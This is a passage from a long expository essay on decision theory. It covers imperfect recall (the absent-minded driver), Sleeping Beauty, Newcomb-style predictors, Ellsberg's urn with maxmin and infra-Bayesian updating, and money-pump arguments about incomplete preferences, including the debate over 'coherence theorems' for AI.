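The driver's belief of 0.6 comes from counting junctions. People disagree about whether to form beliefs this way, most famously in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Someone tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She can't remember earlier awakenings. *Thirders* say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of awakenings follow heads. *Halvers* say 1/2, because she knew she would wake up either way.

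The halving method for the driver takes the probability of each complete trip and divides it equally among the junctions on that trip. A third of trips end at the first junction and the rest reach both, so he is at the first with probability ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ⅔. If he holds his behavior at the other junction fixed, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he abandons the plan.

This method of forming beliefs can also cost money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a problem with the same structure as Beauty's, in which the agent can accept a bet every time it faces a choice. In terms of heads and tails, each bet wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. A halver who considers one bet at a time expects to gain five cents and accepts. But she accepts twice after tails, so she has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2, and loses 45 cents on average. A thirder refuses the bet. Piccione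 and Rubinstein call this "a sort of" money pump, although the halver sometimes wins.

Halvers can avoid the loss by using *evidential decision theory*, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Under causal decision theory, an agent holds its other choices fixed because its present act doesn't cause them. But a choice at one junction is evidence of the same choice at every junction the driver can't distinguish from it, including one he may already have passed. A halver who takes this evidence into account sees that accepting one bet means accepting them all, so he refuses them.

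Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, pair evidential theory with a general version of this method, which assigns probabilities to complete histories. Every trip reaches a junction, so reaching one doesn't change the driver's probabilities for complete trips. Choosing p for both junctions is therefore worth V(p), and he chooses p = 2/3.

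| What the driver's choice settles | How he forms his beliefs | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| This junction and any later one | Counts junctions under the old plan | Continue with probability 1/3 |
| Both junctions, even if one is past | Counts junctions under the new choice | Continue with probability of about 0.53 |
| This junction only | Counts junctions | Indifferent, so 2/3 is acceptable |
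| This junction only | Halves | Continue for certain |
| Both junctions, even if one is past | Halves | Continue with probability 2/3 |

The 0.53 comes from a commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, who explained that maximising this quantity is wrong because it counts the payoff from a trip through both junctions twice, although the driver receives it only once.

So whether the driver's plan and acts agree depends on both how he evaluates acts and how he forms beliefs. If one combination of the two succeeds, that doesn't show that its beliefs are correct. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer finds that thirders who use causal decision theory do best in games where payoffs are added together, while halvers who use it sometimes don't. He doesn't think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe, and the success of halvers who use evidential decision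 theory is one reason for caution.

### Worse plans can pass too

Counting junctions makes the driver value his trip at 1.6 when he reaches a junction, up from 4/3 in the bar, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect. Grove and Halpern, two of the respondents in the 1997 debate, pointed out that he would then refuse an offer of 4/3 to end the trip. Aumann, Hart and Perry likewise observed in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information.

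We can use this to build a trap. Suppose a buyer waits at every junction and offers the driver 1.5 to end the trip there. The best plan is to accept at once, since refusing and driving as before averages only 4/3. But suppose he plans to refuse. At a junction, he counts junctions, holds his other choices fixed and expects 1.6 from refusing, which is more than the offer. He therefore refuses, and follows the worse plan consistently.

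The plan to accept also passes the causal test. A driver who would always accept knows he is at the first junction, and he can't expect more than 1.5 by going on, because he would accept at the next one. The test checks only whether changing one act at a time would help, so it can miss a better plan that requires changing both acts.

An evidential halver avoids this trap by comparing always accepting with always refusing. But that comparison can fail if an agent faces two kinds of choice. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent has a plan worth 1, and it can't do better by changing how it makes only one kind of choice. It could get 5/4 by changing both at once.

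A best plan always passes the evidential test with halving, and any plan that passes that test also passes the causal test with thirding. Tewolde and colleagues credit this general result to a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. Neither implication holds in reverse. Every such problem has a best plan, so at least one plan always passes both tests.

The weaker tests might still be useful, because finding the best plan can be too hard. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. An agent can look for a plan that passes the causal test by making small improvements until none is left, though Tewolde and colleagues give reasons to think that even this is hard in the worst cases. They are interested in forgetful agents partly for practical reasons. For example, copies of one recommendation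 program on many phones may have to act without communicating. If the copies all show users the same content, they learn little, so like the driver they may need to randomise.

These results also assume that the agent's situations divide into separate groups, and that the agent always knows which group it is in but can't tell the situations within that group apart. A driver violates this assumption if he recognises the first junction when he is there but, at the second, is unsure which one he has reached. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops the assumption and constructs a case where the best plan fails the causal test. He also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

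### Predictors as other places

Some of these results apply to agents that someone else predicts. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, since the agent's choice can't change what is already inside.

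But suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent. The agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation, just as the driver can't tell which junction he has reached. If it thinks each is equally likely, taking one box is better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this approach can go. They suggest that if an agent is sure something will act exactly as it does, perhaps it should treat that thing as a copy of itself, so the predictor need not run a real simulation. They then extend thirding to cases where other things depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If these dependences vary smoothly with the policy, causal theory can always endorse the best policy, though it may endorse worse ones too.

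The approach breaks down when a small change in the agent's policy can make a prediction jump. Cooper and colleagues show that in some such cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will make causal theory agree with the best policy. This fits the junction case, where comparing single acts worked because it measured the slope of the plan's value, and there is no slope at a jump.

The same idea applies to counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent and telling the copy that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" could be the real agent or the copy. If it thinks these equally likely and cares about the real agent's money in both cases, it values paying exactly as it would have valued the policy before the toss. It can therefore update on everything it observes and still pay, because hearing "tails"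 doesn't rule out heads. This gives some support to Nesov's comparison between worlds and places, but only where a predictor puts something like a copy of the agent in the other branch.

Alice and Bob have no copies and face no predictor. Their branches interact only through what they value, as the two rooms did for the patients. Still, whether their plan and act agree depends on how they evaluate the act. When no offer comes, they stick with Atlanta if they judge the two cities by the fixed weights that fit their plan, but not if they multiply their utilities again. If they take the weights from their plan, as the driver took his belief of 0.6 from his plan, then plan and act agree even if their preferences violate independence.

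## The urn of unknown proportions: updating that keeps track of unrealised branches

The couple, the mother and the driver all know the odds they face, but often nobody knows the odds. In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent bets on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. Every bet pays the same prize or nothing, so if we set the utility of the prize at 1 and of nothing at 0, a bet's expected utility is its chance of winning.

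| Bet | Winning balls | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose chance they know. No single probability for black explains both choices, because the first requires it to be less than 1/3 and the second requires it to be more.

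The two choices differ only in what a yellow ball pays. Bets on red and on black both lose if the ball is yellow. Changing both to win on yellow gives the other pair of bets. Savage's axiom P2, often called the sure-thing principle, requires the agent's preference to stay the same. It is the counterpart of independence for events without known probabilities.

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) defend people who violate P2, Savage's sure-thing principle. They imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents some deaths and causes others, and nobody knows the probabilities. The official could satisfy all of Savage's axioms by picking probabilities arbitrarily and maximising expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues think this would be irrational, because rational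 beliefs need grounds as well as internal consistency. They accept that violating P2 is also a fault, and conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice.

They find P2 easier to give up in Ellsberg's other experiment, which has two urns. Applying the axiom there involves the event "black from one urn and red from the other", which the agent never observes because it sees only one draw. In the single-urn experiment with 90 balls, the event is "yellow", and the agent can find out whether it happened. This makes the single urn a harder case for them, since we can ask what the agent will do once it knows whether the ball is yellow.

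### Ranking bets by their worst case

One rule that produces Ellsberg's pattern uses a set of *priors*, which are probability distributions that the agent holds before observing anything. For the urn, the set contains a prior for each possible number of black balls, along with the averages of these priors. The agent works out a bet's expected utility under every prior and judges the bet by the lowest result:

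V(f) = the minimum, over all priors p in the set, of the expected utility of f under p

In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy compares this to imagining an adversary who picks the prior.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in 1989. Their agent chooses between *acts*, which assign a lottery to each state of the world, such as each colour the drawn ball could be. Its preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must prefer at least one act to another. If one act gives at least as good a lottery as another in every state, the agent must like it at least as much. The other two axioms are less familiar.

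*Certainty-independence* is the weakened form of independence. For all acts f and g, and every p strictly between 0 and 1:

f ≽ g if and only if pf + (1 − p)h ≽ pg + (1 − p)h

Here h must be constant, meaning it gives the same lottery whatever colour the ball is. Ordinary independence allows h to be any act.

*Uncertainty aversion* requires that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case chance of winning of 0. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin after the draw to decide which of the two bets counts. The agent then wins half the time if the ball is black or yellow, so its chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the proportions. The agent prefers this to either bet because the mixture is a hedge, whereas ordinary independence would require indifference.

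Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The set may contain only one prior, in which case the agent maximises expected utility.

Certainty-independence still requires the agent to maximise expected utility whenever it knows the odds. If f, g and h are all constant, they are lotteries with known odds, and the axiom is then the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. So the agent can't have Allais's preferences, and it can't prefer tossing a fair coin to giving the treat to either child. It also can't switch fallbacks as Alice and Bob do, if their 80% is a known chance. These axioms are weaker than expected utility, but they don't give Garrabrant what he wanted.

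### After the draw

Suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The agent can now bet on red or black. Had the ball been yellow, it would have won either way. Before the draw, the plan to choose black was therefore a bet on black or yellow, with a worst-case chance of winning of 2/3. The plan to choose red was a bet on red or yellow, with a worst-case chance of 1/3, so the agent planned to choose black.

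The obvious way to update is to apply the ordinary rule of conditional probability to each prior separately. If b is a prior's probability of black, then after the announcement:

P(red) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1

P(black) = b / (1/3 + b), which ranges from 0 to 2/3

The worst case is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent abandons its plan. It would pay once to move from red to black and again to move back, like Yudkowsky's agent with the switch.

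An agent that foresees this will pay not to hear the announcement. If it must choose before the announcement, it can bet on "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3 of the prize. If it hears the announcement first, it knows it will choose red, which is worth only 1/3. With a $90 prize and utility proportional to money, it would pay up to $30 to avoid this free information.

### Changing the priors

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 that the agent should keep updating each prior separately, but use only sets of priors for which this never causes a reversal. They call such sets *rectangular*. For the urn, this means that if one prior in the set gives a certain chance that the ball isn't yellow, and another gives a certain chance of red given that it isn't yellow, the set must also contain a prior with both of those chances.

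In our set, both of these chances range from 1/3 to 1. If we combine them freely, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. The worst case for black or yellow falls to 0, while the worst case for red or yellow stays at 1/3. The agent plans to choose red and does so, which is consistent, but it no longer prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, the preference that made the urn interesting. If we instead require the probability of red to be exactly 1/3, the only rectangular sets are those with a single prior, and the agent simply maximises expected utility.

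Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. The original set would have been rectangular if the announcer had planned to say whether the ball was red. An agent that doesn't know which question the announcer will answer can't tell in advance which sets meet the requirement.

In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed another approach, in which the update depends on the agent's plan and the options it had, so that the plan remains acceptable after the observation. In our example, the agent could update only those priors under which at least 15 of the balls are black. The worst case for black is then (1/6) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 1/3. This equals the worst case for red, so the agent has no reason to change its mind.

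But a draw that isn't yellow doesn't rule out an urn with ten black balls. And if yellow had paid nothing on either bet, the agent would have planned to choose red and could have kept all its priors. Two agents that agree about the urn and see the same draw can therefore end up with different beliefs about it, only because they faced different bets.

### Keeping the yellow term

Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, in 2020. They designed it for agents that can't describe the world exactly, for instance because the world contains the agent itself. Such an agent may know some regularities and nothing about the rest, so it uses sets of priors and judges each policy by its worst case.

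When the agent updates, it keeps two things for each prior. The first is an *unnormalised measure*, which it gets by discarding the outcomes it has ruled out without scaling up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The second is a constant, the expected utility its policy would have got on the discarded outcomes under that prior. To judge an option, the agent adds each prior's constant to the option's expected utility under that prior's measure, and takes the lowest total.

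Here is the calculation for three of the possible urns after the announcement that the ball isn't yellow:

| | 0 black, 60 yellow | 30 black, 30 yellow | 60 black, 0 yellow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Weight on black | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | |
| Constant from yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Choose red | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Choose black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

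The agent prefers black, whose worst case is 2/3 against 1/3 for red, as it did before the draw. To keep this preference, it needs the constant as well as the unnormalised weights. Without the constant, the worst cases would be 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and the reversal would return.

The full rule also rescales the totals so that an option that can't win anything more scores 0 and one that is sure to win scores 1. This never changes which option is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent way of updating in 1993, and the main novelty in Kosoy and Appel's work is combining it with a theory of learning.

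The same bookkeeping works for Alice and Bob, if we keep a constant for each person. With an 80% chance of California, that branch contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to Alice's expected utility and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to Bob's. When no offer comes, the couple can score the two cities as follows:

Atlanta: (0.24 + 0.2 × 0.6) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.3024

Boston: (0.24 + 0.2 × 0.3) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.276

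These are the scores of the original plans, so an agent that violates independence doesn't have to remember its plan or refuse to update. It can make a new choice after each observation, as long as it carries the right numbers forward. This makes the idea more useful to Nesov than resolute choice, because it describes separate decisions, made in different situations, that are coherent with one another.

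However, the bookkeeping would preserve almost any ranking of plans. An agent that judged bets by their best case could keep the same constants and choose red just as consistently. The worst-case rule has to be justified by Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, or by the guarantee that the agent's expected utility is at least as high as the value it calculated if the true probabilities are in the set.

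### Paying Omega

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the last part of the introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, applies a later version of the theory to counterfactual mugging. The agent is uncertain which policy Omega has predicted and assumes the worst case. If it acts against the prediction, that branch is a logical contradiction and its probability vanishes.

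The calculation uses losses instead of utilities, on a scale where gaining $10,000 is 0 and losing $100 is 1, so ending up with nothing is a loss of about 0.99. The agent aims to minimise its worst-case expected loss.

| Agent's policy | Omega predicted paying | Omega predicted refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.99 |

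Two cells have only one term because the agent contradicts the prediction on tails, which makes the probability of that branch vanish. The vanished probability adds no loss, so it counts as the best possible outcome, and an adversary choosing the prediction gains nothing from it. The agent therefore does best by paying.

The infra-Bayesian agent would still pay after updating on tails. The constant it carries forward for heads is large if Omega predicted payment and tiny if Omega predicted refusal, so the worst case for refusing is still much worse than the worst case for paying. A reply in the comments on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* uses this problem to distinguish infra-Bayesianism from evidential decision theory. The two theories agree about Newcomb's problem, but an evidential agent that has seen tails keeps its $100.

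This result requires that Omega be a perfect predictor and that the agent already have a hypothesis describing how Omega works. In the theory, agents are supposed to learn such hypotheses by facing the same problem many times, but Nesov's agent plays only once. The problem must also be *pseudocausal*. This condition fails if some worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the worse policy.

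One version of Newcomb's problem fails the test. Both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts $1 million in the second only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent would do so but assumes that Omega has predicted otherwise. The second box is then empty, so the agent can never contradict the prediction. In its worst-case calculation, what it would do with a full box therefore makes no difference. It can achieve the best score its model allows even if it would take both boxes on seeing the second one full, although a policy of taking only the full box would earn $1 million. If Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake and the game repeats often enough, the agent can contradict the prediction, and taking only the full box is again the best policy.

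The same method applies to Leong's dilemma, where an agent that pays $1 on both sides of the coin loses only $1. If the agent plans to pay on both sides, the worst case is that Omega has predicted it would pay on one side and refuse on the other. If the coin lands on the first side, the agent pays and suffers the damage. If it lands on the second, there is a contradiction. The expected loss is ½, on a scale where losing $1,000,001 is 1 and losing nothing is 0. Paying on only one side also has an expected loss of ½, so the agent is indifferent between the two policies.

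If the agent plays twice, the worst case for paying on both sides falls to about ¼ per round, while the worst case for paying on only one side stays at ½. But Leong stipulated that Omega never does this again. An earlier version of the theory, in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, gives infinite reward for a contradiction. An adversary would then avoid any prediction with even a small chance of being wrong, so the agent would pay on both sides in a single round. This still wouldn't help with the transparent boxes, where the chance of a contradiction is zero. How well infra-Bayesian agents imitate updateless ones therefore depends partly on the reward we choose to assign to a contradiction.

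### Is the agent's caution a mistake?

In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein criticised the attempt to treat Ellsberg's pattern as rational, arguing that it leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information and caring about sunk costs. As we saw, the agent that updates each prior separately does avoid information. An agent that follows Kosoy and Appel's rule has no reason to, because it will carry out its best plan and so loses nothing by hearing the announcement.

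But that agent does let its choice depend on something that didn't happen. Suppose a yellow ball would have paid a fraction y of the prize on either bet. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the agent's worst-case totals are:

Choose red: 1/3

Choose black: 2y/3

The agent chooses black if y is more than ½ and red if y is less, even though the ball isn't yellow and the agent's chances of winning from here are the same for every y.

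A defender can point out that the draw is evidence about the urn. A ball that isn't yellow is more likely to come from an urn with few yellow balls, and therefore many black ones. Updating each prior separately ignores this, since it treats an urn where the observation had a chance of 1/3 the same as one where it was certain. The unnormalised weights preserve the difference. So part of what looked like a conflict between the plan and the evidence came from using the evidence poorly. But this can't be the whole answer, because the evidence is the same whatever yellow would have paid.

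The original appeal of betting on black or yellow does not seem to justify the dependence either. That bet was attractive because each colour protected the agent against a shortage of the other, but the protection no longer helps once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Unlike the mother's coin toss, the protection seems to leave the agent no reason to choose black now, other than having planned to.

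Rules other than the worst-case rule also produce this dependence. In *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, Huntley and Troffaes prove that when an agent chooses whole plans, what it does in one part of a decision tree can be independent of the rest only if its choices come from a complete and transitive ranking. Several popular rules for sets of probabilities don't provide such a ranking. The worst-case rule does, but its choices in the urn example still depend on other parts of the tree, so a ranking isn't enough to guarantee independence.

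Al-Najjar and Weinstein also objected that the "beliefs" in these theories aren't really beliefs, because the theories have no useful account of updating. This is a strong objection to Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, where an agent's conclusions about the urn depend on its bets. It is weaker against Kosoy and Appel's, because changing what yellow paid would change only the constants in our table, not the weights on red and black. We can therefore read the weights as what the agent has learned and the constants as what it had at stake. The rescaled totals mix the two, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities.

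They explain Ellsberg's pattern as a rule of thumb applied in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so it is sensible to stay away, but nobody has rigged the odds in the experiment. This may well be why people choose as they do. But it doesn't answer Gilboa and colleagues, whose health official faces no opponent and still has no grounds for choosing one probability over another.

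Adam Elga objected to imprecise probabilities on different grounds, and his example can be adapted to the urn. A seller offers two tickets in turn. The first wins $15 if the ball is black and loses $10 otherwise, and the second wins $15 if the ball isn't black and loses $10 if it is. In its worst case, the first ticket loses $10 on average, and in its own worst case the second loses about $1.67. An agent that judges each ticket alone refuses both, although together they are certain to win $5. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* disputes Elga's conclusion that probabilities must be precise. The worst-case agent can avoid refusing both by judging the tickets together. If it knows about both offers, it will buy the first, and once it holds the first it will want the second.

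A more common worry is that worst-case reasoning is far too pessimistic, since it would have an agent plan on a stroke in the next few seconds merely because one is possible. Infra-Bayesian agents assign ordinary probabilities to many hypotheses, each with its own set of priors, and assume the worst only within each hypothesis. A hypothesis can cap the chance of a stroke at a low value, so the agent need not plan on one. If the agent loses everything under some hypothesis whatever it does, that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every option and doesn't affect the choice.

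### Learning with sets of priors

Recent work has focused on whether such agents can learn. The usual measure is *regret*, the difference between how well a learner does and how well it could have done if it had known the truth from the start.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) considers a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. The true hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the learner's regret is how far it falls short of what it could have guaranteed had it known that set. That guarantee is an easier target than the best choice in hindsight, since even someone who knew the set couldn't have predicted which distribution would come up.

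*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives an example of a hypothesis that specifies very little. It recommends one action in each situation and sets a lower limit on a quantity that the agent can expect from taking it. It leaves the agent completely ignorant about all other actions. No single probability distribution could express this, because a distribution always gives a definite expectation for every action.

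*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that such agents do better than conventional learners in the worst case. That matters to anyone who needs guarantees, but it has limited bearing on whether the rule is rational, since the worst case is what the rule tries to improve. Someone who doubts that an agent should care so much about the worst case will want to know how the agents perform in other cases.

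### What the agent must know about yellow

Kosoy and Appel's rule requires information that an ordinary updating agent doesn't need. To choose between red and black, the agent must know what a yellow ball would have paid, and how likely yellow was under each prior. This information is easy to get for an urn, but harder when the agent would have had to act on the other branch.

Suppose that after a yellow draw, the agent wins the prize only if it solves a puzzle. If its chance of solving the puzzle is more than ½, it should choose black when the ball isn't yellow, and if its chance is less, it should choose red. The agent therefore has to know how likely it would have been to solve the puzzle, even though it faces no puzzle when the ball isn't yellow. If it overestimates its ability, it may choose black when it should choose red.

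A realistic agent would have to estimate its own behaviour on a vast number of branches like this. It also has to value the results using its original utilities, because if its tastes change, the constants no longer measure what it cares about. An agent that first hears of the bet after the announcement has no constants to carry forward. It must reconstruct them from some earlier standpoint, which is the same problem that updateless agents face.

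An expected utility maximiser with a single prior avoids these difficulties as long as its choice doesn't affect what happens on the other branches. The unrealised branch then contributes a single constant, which is the same for every option, so the agent can forget the branch without changing its choice. This is a practical argument for independence that doesn't depend on anyone being exploited, because an agent that violates the axiom has to keep track of what might have happened, while one that satisfies it often doesn't.

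## Options that cannot be ranked: coherence without complete preferences

Alice and Bob, the mother, and the agent with the urn can all rank any two plans, even though they violate independence or its counterpart for unknown odds. Completeness, the axiom that guarantees such a ranking, is also open to doubt. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory and found it, unlike the others, hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

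If an agent can't rank two options, its preferences don't determine which to take, and several arbitrary picks in a row could leave it worse off than when it started. The last candidate for a coherence principle is a rule that links those picks without requiring the agent to rank every pair of options.

### A gap is not a tie

Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg (A) and its long-lost wedding album (B), and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as an extra dollar settles a choice between two pots of ten dollars. But adding a dollar to the egg, or taking one away, may still leave the agent with no preference between the egg and the album. If the agent prefers A to the egg minus a dollar (A-minus) but can't rank B against either of them, it has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album.

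An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to choose something. It may pick arbitrarily between A and B, and between B and A-minus (a worse version of A), but never pick A-minus over A. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would take B over A-minus every time.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers the worry that completeness demands too much of a limited mind. A calculator can work out sums without storing every answer, and an agent likewise needs only a disposition to reach a ranking when it compares two options. This answer works for an agent that hasn't yet compared two options, but not for one that has compared them carefully and still finds no ranking.

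### Two swaps and a lost dollar

The agent starts with the egg (A) and knows that two offers are coming. It can swap A for B, and if it does, it can then swap B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but if it makes both, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less than if it had kept A.

This pump is weaker than the ones against independence, because the agent's preferences don't force it to accept either offer. Gustafsson calls such pumps *non-forcing* and notes that they are poor schemes for the seller, who might end up just trading an album for an egg.

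### What the cited theorems establish

Several writers on AI safety had claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. They inferred that sufficiently advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them states the claim about dominated strategies.

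| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets with a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
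| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies fit some set of weights | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

Gustafsson's money pumps link the axioms to losses, but they aren't theorems in this sense, because they rely on substantive assumptions such as separability. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. If an agent with incomplete preferences can escape the pump for completeness, the other pumps don't apply to it, at least in the form he gives them.

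Some readers objected to the title. One compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem might not hold. On this view, any proof that certain principles give an agent a certain property can count as a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that he was using the definition implicit in the argument about AI, and that the argument fails whatever we call the theorems. The objection to the title seems fair, but completeness still needs a defence.

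### Refusing what is worse than a past option

Thornley avoids the money pump with a rule that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When the agent swaps the egg (A) for the album, it turns down A. It likes A-minus less than A, so it refuses the second swap and keeps the album. It could also have kept the egg at the start, so it doesn't end up with A-minus either way.

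The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it foresees the offers and its own later choices. Here is the proof for a simple case:

1. The agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. Foreseeing this choice, it would move on only if at least one of B and C was no worse than A.
2. Suppose the rule now makes it act against its preferences. The rule must forbid B, because B is worse than A, and so make the agent take C although it prefers B.
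3. Since C is worse than B and B is worse than A, C is worse than A by transitivity.
4. Both options are then worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

The rule therefore avoids Gustafsson's dilemma for resolute agents. An agent that holds the album and refuses A-minus had no preference between the two, so it can base the refusal on its past choices without acting against its preferences or changing them.

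As Thornley words it, though, the rule doesn't prevent some losses. Suppose an agent is offered a swap of A for B, then a swap of B for A-plus, the egg with an extra dollar. If the agent keeps A at the first offer, it obeys the rule, since it hasn't previously turned anything down, but it could have had A-plus. Thornley raises this case against an earlier proposal by John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. Thornley's own rule needs an addition to prevent the same loss.

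Another problem arises when a trade involves chance. Suppose the agent gives up A for a ticket with a 99% chance of A-plus and a 1% chance of a choice between A-minus and nothing. This may be a good trade, but if the agent is unlucky, both remaining options are worse than A, and the rule forbids them both. The proof doesn't apply here, because the agent gave up A for a chance at A-plus and didn't get it. To handle both cases, the rule has to compare whole plans.

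### Petersen's version

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supplies a rule of this kind, called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each point, the agent considers the plans its present preferences allow, and picks any that wasn't strictly dominated earlier by another such plan. After the swap for the album, the agent's present preferences allow it to take A-minus, but the rule doesn't, because keeping A was a better plan. When the offers lead to A-plus instead, keeping A is worse than swapping twice, so the agent rejects that plan at the start and aims for B or A-plus.

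The test of present preferences comes from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which argues that rational preferences need be neither complete nor transitive. They need only avoid cycles in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. In Petersen's description of Bradley's choice rule, the agent first eliminates every option it considers worse than another, then any option it finds exactly as good as one already eliminated. Suppose the agent prefers A-plus to A and is indifferent between A and a necklace, but can't compare the necklace with A-plus. It eliminates A, and then the necklace.

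Petersen wants agents to be *invulnerable*, which means that they are never compelled by their preferences into a sure loss and never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain by picking arbitrarily. He proves that his rule achieves this for each of the three kinds of agent we met with the mother and her treat:

- A naive agent, which keeps making new plans, ends up with an undominated result when it knows what every choice leads to. This also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
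- A sophisticated agent, which predicts its later choices, does so even without that condition. The result therefore covers some problems with predictors. Bradley's rule alone would not be enough here.
- A resolute agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another from the start, so Petersen needs no separate proof.

Unlike the naive mother, Petersen's naive agent is safe, because its rule looks back at the plans it used to have.

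### A pump that does force the agent

Gustafsson gives a stronger money-pump argument for completeness. He asks which choice is at fault when the agent swaps A for B and then B for A-minus. By separability, choosing A-minus over B can't be irrational, because the agent has no preference between them and A is no longer available. The fault must lie in giving up A. He also holds that a choice's rationality can't depend on what the agent does later. So giving up A is irrational even if the agent then keeps B, and a rational agent should never exchange A for a choice between A-minus and B.

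With this precaution in place, he can force an agent with gaps to pay. Let B-minus be the album minus a dollar, and A-double-minus the egg minus two dollars. The agent starts with A and knows all four offers:

| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-minus | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A-double-minus | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B-minus | Keeps A |

The agent reasons backwards from offer 4, where it might choose either A or B-minus. Declining offer 3 therefore risks B-minus when it could have B, so it would accept B as a precaution. At offer 2 it would choose between A-double-minus and B, and might pick either. Declining offer 1 therefore risks A-double-minus when it could have A-minus. So it accepts A-minus, although it could have kept A by declining every offer.

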